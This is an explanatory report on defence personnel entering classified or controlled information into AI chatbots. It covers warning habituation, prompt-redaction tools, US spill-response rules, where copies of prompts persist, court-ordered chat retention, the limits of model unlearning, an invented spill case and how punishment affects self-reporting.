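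The result carries over only partly to AI. An employee who receives phishing e-mails has to stay alert for deception among hundreds of genuine messages. A petty officer who wants to upload a leave roster only has to know about the ban on personal data, and a short lesson can teach him that. The trial is more discouraging for slips, such as pasting the wrong paragraph, because avoiding them takes attention.

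### Warnings that people stop noticing

An organisation could instead remind people as they type, but people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly (habituation). Probably few people still read the consent banner on Defense Department computers.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision fell sharply after only the second viewing. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. In the laboratory, attention to the warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people heeded warnings about phone app permissions much less by the end, but the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing in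 appearance.

Warnings can still work outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Users heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, clicking through between 7% and 23% of them. But Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. One explanation the researchers suggested is that Firefox remembers a user's exception for a site, so its users see fewer repeated warnings.

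The design of warnings about AI prompts therefore matters. Users will soon stop noticing a permanent line above the chat box that says "Do not enter classified information". A filter that warns only about suspicious prompts would show warnings much less often. At the invented accuracy rates used earlier, it would flag about one prompt in 92, so someone who sends ten prompts a day would see a warning roughly every nine working days.

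The user would see the warning too rarely to tire of it, but about eleven of every twelve warnings would be false. She may conclude that the filter is usually wrong and click through the correct warning too. The organisation should therefore warn only where the filter is fairly reliable, and the warning should quote the words that triggered it so that she can check them quickly.

### Tools that help users remove details

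Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescriber*, tested a browser extension that finds personal details in a prompt before the user sends it and offers to replace them or make them more general. In a study with 12 people, it helped participants disclose less. They rated a version that used a small language model about as highly as one that used GPT-4o, which is encouraging for defence users because an organisation can run a small model on its own computers.

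In *Adanonymizer*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a plug-in that lets users choose how much privacy to give up for a better answer. The 36 participants edited their prompts faster with it than with the alternatives and preferred it overall. The researchers also surveyed 221 people, who often disclosed sensitive information to chatbots even though they recognised the risk. Training that only explains the risk would do little for such users.

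Both trials were small and concerned personal details. A tool like the ones tested could remove such details from the leave roster before someone enters it into GenAI.mil. But it would probably turn the lieutenant's first prompt into the half-corrected version, with the radar sentence still in place.

### Talking to a chatbot

People may also reveal more to a chatbot because it doesn't feel like telling a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people answered questions from an on-screen character. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so.

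*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), by the independent analyst Michael Aaron Cody, cites research finding that users often tell conversational agents more than they tell people or questionnaires, especially when the system feels anonymous and does not judge them. Senior officers can be drawn to chatbots too. "Chat and I are really close lately," Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, said at a convention, according to Small Wars Journal. He used the chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged his subordinates to do the same.

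These studies fit defence work poorly. They measure what people reveal about themselves, while the danger here is that users will reveal information about their employer. GenAI.mil's users also log in with a government ID on a monitored computer, so they have little reason to feel anonymous. They may still feel at ease with a tool they talk to every day, but Saltsman's simpler explanation, that people add context to get better answers, probably accounts for more of the excess detail in office prompts.

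### Whether training can keep users careful

Cody argues that this ease is the main danger. In *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link*, published in Small Wars Journal in March 2026, he wrote that the risk "is not ignorance, it is normalization". He argues that when staff use a chatbot for everyday work, temporary allowances become standard practice and people stop seeing them as allowances. In his September article he called it a "critical mistake" to believe that training can solve this. His example is the online game War Thunder, whose players have repeatedly posted restricted documents on its forums to win arguments about weapons. Those players probably knew that they should not, which supports his point that the risk is not ignorance. But they were trying to impress other people, which is not a motive for someone who asks a chatbot for a summary.

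Gregory Touhill, the retired general at Carnegie Mellon, and Caleb Withers, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are more hopeful. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Withers said that good training, common sense and protocols, along with official tools, would help protect information. Touhill said the security problem combines hardware, software and "wetware", meaning people, and warned that nobody can wipe a system clean once information is in it. If he is right, preventing mistakes matters more than correcting them, and training is one of the few measures that take effect before the user types.

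Cody and Withers disagree less than Cody's language suggests. Cody accepts that rules, training and accreditation can reduce the risk, and Withers does not claim that training alone is enough. They differ on how much of the problem comes from people who don't know the rules and how much from people who have stopped caring. The 2025 launch produced many users who didn't know the rules, since the department gave people a tool whose limits had rarely been explained to them. Withers has the better case for these users. Cody's worry applies more to someone in her second year on the platform, and the phishing trial and the studies of habituation suggest that another online course would do little for her. A change in the tool, such as a block on the riskiest uploads, would probably do more.

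Cody offers no measurements to show that discipline wears down, but the Pentagon could check his claim in its own logs. If he is right, the same users should enter barred information more often per thousand prompts in their twelfth month than in their third. Officials could also use the waiting list to test the training fairly. They could give out the next places by lottery, then compare the prompts of people who got a place with those of people still waiting.

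## Responding when protected information has been entered

A planner who types a Secret paragraph into an IL5 chatbot may notice the mistake within a minute, or a colleague may find the text days later. Security staff then have to find every copy, erase what they can and judge what an opponent could have learned. The American rules for this predate chatbots. Most of their steps still work, but AI tools make it harder to find copies and to prove that they have been erased.

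### The procedure in the American rules

Agencies work from three sets of rules. Control IR-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures for federal systems, applies to any information on a system not authorised to hold it, so it covers CUI as well as secrets. The regulation 32 CFR 2001.48, part of eCFR's *Safeguarding*, covers only classified information. The most detailed instructions are in Volume 3 of DoD Manual 5200.01, which the Department of the Air Force's *DoDM5200.01V3_AFMAN16-1404V3* (2022) combines with the service's own additions. Together they lead to seven steps:

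1. Report immediately, without repeating the content. Anyone who learns of a possible disclosure has to tell the head of the unit and its security manager, or the next level up if one of them may be involved.
2. Isolate the affected accounts and machines, but keep the data as evidence. Everything affected counts as classified at the level of the spilled text until someone has verified the clean-up.
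3. Find every copy, including copies on other systems.
4. Notify the owner, normally the official with authority to classify the information. If it came from another agency or a foreign government, they must hear about it too. Once told of a compromise, the owner has 72 hours to say whether the information stays classified.
5. Erase the copies. Technicians may overwrite and reuse a disk that held Secret text. For Top Secret they have no approved method short of destroying the disk, although the unit may keep using it as a Top Secret disk.
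6. Assess the damage. The department aims to finish within six months, but it requires an assessment only for espionage, intelligence information and leaks to the media, and encourages one in other cases.
7. Correct the cause, which may be a missing rule or a badly designed tool as well as a careless person.

According to STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025), the manual requires units to prepare and test clean-up procedures in advance, and inspectors can record a lack of spill procedures or training as a failing.

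NIST tells organisations to report a spill through a channel that was not involved in it, because a warning that quotes the secret, or replies to the message containing it, makes another copy. Some guidance for AI users has not followed this advice. The Department of the Air Force told users of its chatbot NIPRGPT that they could report a security incident through the chatbot's own "Feedback & Support" feature, which sent a message to an ordinary mailbox. An airman who pasted the protected paragraph into the report would have spilled it a second time. The Marine Corps message on GenAI.mil gives an e-mail address for system errors and general questions, but no contact for spills. Users need a telephone number for reporting spills, and should say only which chat is affected and when it took place.

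NIST's list of steps also puts erasing the information before looking for other contaminated systems. With an AI tool, responders should look for other systems first, because the chat and its sharing records show where the text went. For the same reason, the user should not delete the chat, although that will probably be her first impulse.

### Where copies of a prompt may sit

An e-mail leaves copies in mailboxes, on servers and in backups, and administrators have decades of practice finding them. An AI tool stores copies in several more places that the user never sees. The table lists the usual ones, though not every tool has all of them.

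| Place | Can anyone erase it? | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Yes, including copies that colleagues received through sharing | Platform administrator, by checking the server |
| Uploaded files | Yes, but each project or custom assistant may have its own copy | Platform administrator |
| Search index | Yes, if the software links each entry to its source file; otherwise by rebuilding the index | Administrator of the index |
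| Assistant memory | Yes, but often separately from the chat | Platform administrator; the user can check only what the tool shows her |
| Logs | Usually, after investigators have moved a copy to a classified system | Security staff who run the logs |
| Backups | Rarely one item at a time; operators usually destroy the whole backup or wait for it to expire | Backup operator |
| Provider's records | Only by the provider | The provider, in writing; the customer can rarely check |
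| Training data | Yes, before training starts; not reliably afterwards | The provider before training; nobody with certainty afterwards |

The search index is easy to overlook because it may hold only lists of numbers, but it can be possible to reconstruct the text from them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) exactly reconstructed 92% of short passages from such lists. The passages were 32 tokens (word fragments) long, or about two sentences, which is enough to contain a unit, a date and a place. An index built from a Secret document therefore needs the same treatment as the document.

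An AI assistant's memory feature carries facts from one chat into later ones. If a planner mentions the date of a movement, the tool may save a note about it and add that note to her prompts next month. The note may remain even if she deletes the original chat.

Responders can easily make new copies of protected information while searching for it. An administrator who types a Secret sentence into an unclassified search box adds it to the search log, and one who asks the chatbot about it starts another contaminated chat. Searching by account, time and chat number is safer. Responders also need to check what the tool did with the text, since it may have sent part of it to a web search or let an agent e-mail it.

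The manual's instructions on overwriting suit a disk the unit owns. A cloud provider spreads many customers' data across many disks, so the unit can't collect the affected disk. Some services can instead destroy the encryption key, which makes the stored text unreadable, but this works well only if the key protects nothing else that people need.

Information entered into a public tool is even harder to contain, because the agency can't isolate the provider's servers. The agency can have the user show security staff her account, record what she entered, and then delete the chat, the files and any saved memory. It can also ask the provider to remove its copies, which Senator Grassley asked about after CISA's acting director uploaded files to ChatGPT.

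For classified information, such a request is itself risky because it tells people without clearances which of millions of chats contains a secret. The manual requires staff to protect information about a spill. If the secret is beyond the US government's jurisdiction and nobody can recover it, even the report and the location of the loss become classified at the same level as the secret. An officer who had typed a Secret paragraph into DeepSeek's website therefore probably could not write to the company at all. With an American provider, the agency can try to reach a few employees with clearances. NIST suggests agreeing on responsibilities with outside providers of security services before an incident, which also makes sense for AI companies.

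### Deleted chats and the 2025 court order

A court can stop a provider from deleting a chat, even if the provider has promised to delete it. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that would otherwise be deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and suspected that users had deleted chats in which ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

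OpenAI normally removed deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days. According to the company, the order suspended this for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most developers using its models. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions, or to customers whose contracts provided for no data retention. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it.

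The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had saved by then. If someone pasted CUI into a personal account in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same afternoon, it would have disappeared from the account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy well past the usual 30 days. Neither the user nor their employer could have prevented this.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million older chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing those details protects the users, but a sentence about a bridging company's route would probably remain. The chance that the sample exposed any one military secret was low, because it was small compared with everything ChatGPT had produced and court rules limited who could read it. An agency that writes "deleted" in its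 incident report should still say who deleted what, and whether a court or a law required anyone to keep a copy.

Duties to preserve data also apply to approved tools. US agencies must by law preserve many of their records, and courts can order them to keep evidence. But with an approved tool, the government can copy the data to a classified system before erasing it from the chatbot.

### Removing information from a trained model

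If a provider has already trained a model on the text, deleting the stored copy does not change the model. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, for every batch of text. Each weight affects many unrelated answers, so an engineer can't look up where the model stores a paragraph. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the text, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

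Researchers have looked for a cheaper method, which they call unlearning. They adjust a finished model until it stops giving certain information and try to leave its other abilities intact. Several tests suggest that this often hides the information without removing it:

- In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts out of language models and then recovered the "deleted" answers up to 38% of the time. Some of their attacks inspected the model's internal calculations, while others only rephrased the question.
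- In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After the researchers rounded the weights to fewer digits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.
- In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models then recovered much of their accuracy on the other forgotten facts, reaching 88% of the original level.

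These tests overstate the danger from a single spill in one respect. The researchers mostly used facts that the models had learned well, and models are much more likely to memorise text they see many times. A paragraph that appears once among billions may leave no recoverable trace. But this is hard to confirm, because testing the model means asking it about the secret, and a hundred failed attempts don't show that the next one would fail.

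The provider should look for the protected text in data waiting to be used for training, while it can still delete the text. If a model has already been trained on it, the provider can withdraw that model and return to an earlier version. This is practical for a small model that the military has adapted for its own use, but a company is unlikely to withdraw a public chatbot's model over one contract file.

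### A Secret paragraph found after two days

In this invented case, a captain pastes a paragraph about a fuel delivery into an IL5 chatbot at 09:00 on Monday. The paragraph has no classification marking, and she copied it from an unclassified notes file. The chat belongs to a project that 14 people share. She puts the chatbot's summary on a slide, saves the slide to the project, and e-mails it to 22 people on Tuesday afternoon. At 09:00 on Wednesday, a warrant officer opens the project for the first time and recognises the delivery date from a Secret order.

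| Time after discovery | Action |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The warrant officer closes the project and walks to the security manager. She tells him the project's name and the time of the chat, and leaves out the date. |
| 0:30 | He calls the platform's incident team on a secure line. They freeze the project, so that nobody can open, share or delete anything in it, and keep it out of that night's backup. |
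| 1:00 | He asks the members, in person or by secure phone, not to open, forward or delete their copies. |
| 2:00 | He notifies the owner of the information over SIPRNet. |
| 2:00 to 6:00 | Cleared administrators follow the chat through the logs. They find the summary, the slide, the e-mail, three laptops with the slide on them, and three nightly backups (two of the project and one of the mail server). |
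| 6:00 | Mail staff block the message in all 22 mailboxes, and technicians collect the laptops. |
| 8:00 | Investigators move a copy of the chat and the logs to a Secret system as evidence. |
| 24:00 | Administrators erase the chat, the files, the index entries, any saved memory and the e-mails. They lock away the backups as Secret until they can destroy them. |
| Up to 74:00 | The owner confirms that the paragraph is still Secret. She has already started to change the delivery date. |

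The team freezes one project and leaves the rest of the platform running. Shutting down GenAI.mil over one paragraph would take a tool away from well over a million people, who might turn to public chatbots instead. The planning cell needs a new, empty project to continue its work. NIST includes a measure for keeping staff working while technicians clean a system.

The logs show that nine of the 14 members opened the chat or the slide. Five of those nine were also among the 22 people who received the e-mail, so 26 people may have read the paragraph. Four of the 26 have no clearance. The security manager explains to those four why the information needs protection, what to do if someone asks about it and what penalties apply if they pass it on. He may also ask them to sign a statement. The other 22 mainly need to be told that what they read was Secret.

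None of the 26 may treat the date as public. After a large leak, the Department of Defense (2023) reminded staff that disclosure, intentional or not, does not change the classification of information. If the owner moves the delivery, the old date may lose much of its value, and she can then declassify it.

Under the Air Force's rules, a commander has three duty days to appoint someone other than the security manager to lead the inquiry. That person normally has ten duty days to establish what happened. Here, he asks where the captain got the paragraph and learns that a major had typed it into the notes file on Friday, after a Secret briefing. Entering it into the chatbot was therefore the second spill. NIST asks responders to look for systems that became contaminated afterwards, but he also has to trace the first spill through the shared drive, its weekend backups and everyone who opened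 the notes.

If the captain had noticed the mistake at 09:05 on Monday and called the security manager, the administrators would have had to erase only one chat from the AI platform, with no backups or e-mail to delete. They would also have learned about the major's file two days sooner.

### Inadvertent, negligent and deliberate acts

The Department of the Air Force sorts security incidents by what the person intended and how careful they were. An inadvertent act is an accident, such as the captain's use of unmarked text. A negligent act is a failure to take reasonable care, which probably describes the major's typing of a Secret briefing on an unclassified computer. A willful act is one the person committed knowingly.

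These labels do not match the distinction safety specialists make between slips, wrong judgements and rule-breaking. An investigator may call a slip negligent if the page had a large "SECRET" stamp on it. The contracting officer who uses his home chatbot to summarise a document before a deadline breaks a rule on purpose, so he could receive the same label as someone who gives documents to a foreign embassy. A fair investigator would record both whether he intended to break the rule and whether he intended to disclose anything.

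When behaviour is labelled willful or negligent, the Air Force requires commanders to enter it in the record used for clearances and to send the report to the officials who decide on them. It does not require this for inadvertent acts. Losing a clearance can end a career, since many defence jobs, in government and industry, require one. For contractors working on a base, the employer normally decides on discipline, but the government can suspend their clearance or refuse them entry to the base.

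Most cases probably end more mildly. The Air Force's tracking form includes a sample entry in which a civilian's résumé on a website contained Top Secret information. The entry labels the act negligent and lists the consequences as retraining and five days without network access.

The manual uses the word "violation" less consistently. It describes violations as knowing, willful or negligent, but the Air Force counts every classified data spill as a violation and an unauthorised disclosure, however quickly technicians clean it up. The captain's honest mistake would therefore be an inadvertent violation, which the first definition seems to rule out. The manual also accepts that an inquiry may find no unauthorised disclosure occurred. Counting every spill gives the Air Force complete statistics, but the word "violation" sounds like an accusation and may make people slower to report.

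Service members can also be punished under military law. Tully Legal's *Generative AI at the DoW* describes a hypothetical executive officer who enters classified information into GenAI.mil for a weekly report. The law firm argues that he may have broken Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobeying orders, and Article 134, which covers conduct that harms good order and discipline. If he signs a report containing something the chatbot made up, Article 107 on false official statements may also apply. A commander can punish lesser offences without a trial. The firm defends service members against such charges, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it is right that blaming the chatbot would be a weak defence.

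A federal law makes it a crime to let defence information leave its proper place through gross negligence. It applies to both civilians and military personnel, but prosecutors have rarely used it. The regulation on classified information requires agencies to involve their lawyers before taking any formal action beyond a reprimand, and to involve the Justice Department too if they expect a prosecution.

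### Users and their leaders

The services have assigned responsibility differently. In September 2023 a memo from the Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, held an organisation's leadership accountable for vulnerabilities and violations that users create with large language models, according to Federal News Network. In January 2026 the Marine Corps made each user accountable for any products he or she derives from GenAI.mil.

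The Marine Corps was mainly concerned with the chatbot's answers, which it told users to check before using. Rathbun was also concerned with what users enter, and warned that the tools save every prompt. The Marine Corps message cites the Navy's 2023 guidance as a reference and does not withdraw it, so a Marine who pastes a leave roster into GenAI.mil may be at fault, and his commander may also be held responsible.

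This division of responsibility is sensible if both the user and his leaders are held to their part. The user is the only person who sees the text before it leaves, but his leaders choose the training, the default settings and the list of approved tools. The captain in the invented case could not have seen a marking that the major had left out, while a commander could have given the cell a classified system with a decent chatbot. In practice, the user tends to be held responsible because logs record his name but not his leaders' decisions, such as postponing training.

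The manual offers some protection against this. The official who leads an inquiry should not recommend punishment, since that decision belongs to the commander or manager. Investigators have to consider whether procedures, training and supervision contributed, and discipline that ignores such factors "shall not be considered an acceptable response". But the commander who decides how far the training was at fault may also have chosen it.

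### Punishment and early reporting

For the first two days, only the captain was likely to notice that something had gone wrong with her chat. Filters miss unmarked text, and reviewers can't read every conversation. An organisation that wants to learn of a spill before the nightly backup therefore depends on users to report their own mistakes, and it has to consider whether punishment deters them from doing so.

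Aviation has long encouraged people to report their own mistakes. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days, the regulator can still find that the pilot broke them, but it generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate breaches, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

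In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents, protected those who did so promptly from punishment and allowed fines for those who did not report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year.

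The jump is too large to be chance, but protection from punishment may not be the only cause. Reporting also became compulsory, the categories of reportable events probably grew, and the controllers knew that everyone was watching the new system. The rise shows that controllers had kept most of what they knew to themselves under the old rules, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

Hospital staff give other reasons for not reporting. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia. The most common barrier, which 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses mentioned, was never hearing what happened to their reports. If a defence ministry removed the threat of punishment but never told the captain what it had found and changed, reporting might not improve much.

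The comparison between disclosing secrets and making cockpit errors has limits. A pilot usually shares the danger he creates, so he has a strong reason to be careful even if nobody will punish him. A contracting officer who breaks the rule by using a public chatbot to summarise forty pages saves time, and the harm falls on others. If he could clear himself each time by reporting it, he would probably keep doing it. NASA can also hide a pilot's identity from the regulator, but spill responders need to know whose account to search.

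Because of these differences, protection for people who report spills should be narrow. A commander could promise that people who report an inadvertent spill the same day and help with the clean-up will not be punished. He could treat a negligent spill more mildly if it was reported promptly, and give no protection for deliberate breaches or for hiding a mistake. The security manager would know the person's name but could leave it out of reports that don't need it. Under the Air Force's current rules, the commander could not keep negligence out of the clearance record, so the department would have to change those rules if it wanted the promise to cover people like the major.

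Without such a promise, the current rules give people who hesitate a reason to stay silent. Everyone must report a possible disclosure immediately, so someone who waits a day has a second breach to admit. People who aren't sure whether the text was classified are the most likely to wait, and they most need to ask.

Commanders also need to be careful with the running total of incidents that each Air Force security office keeps for the year and passes up on request. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A headquarters that compared bases by the number of spills could praise the ones where people don't report them. It would learn more from the average time between a spill and the first report, which it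 could calculate if the form had a column for the date of discovery.
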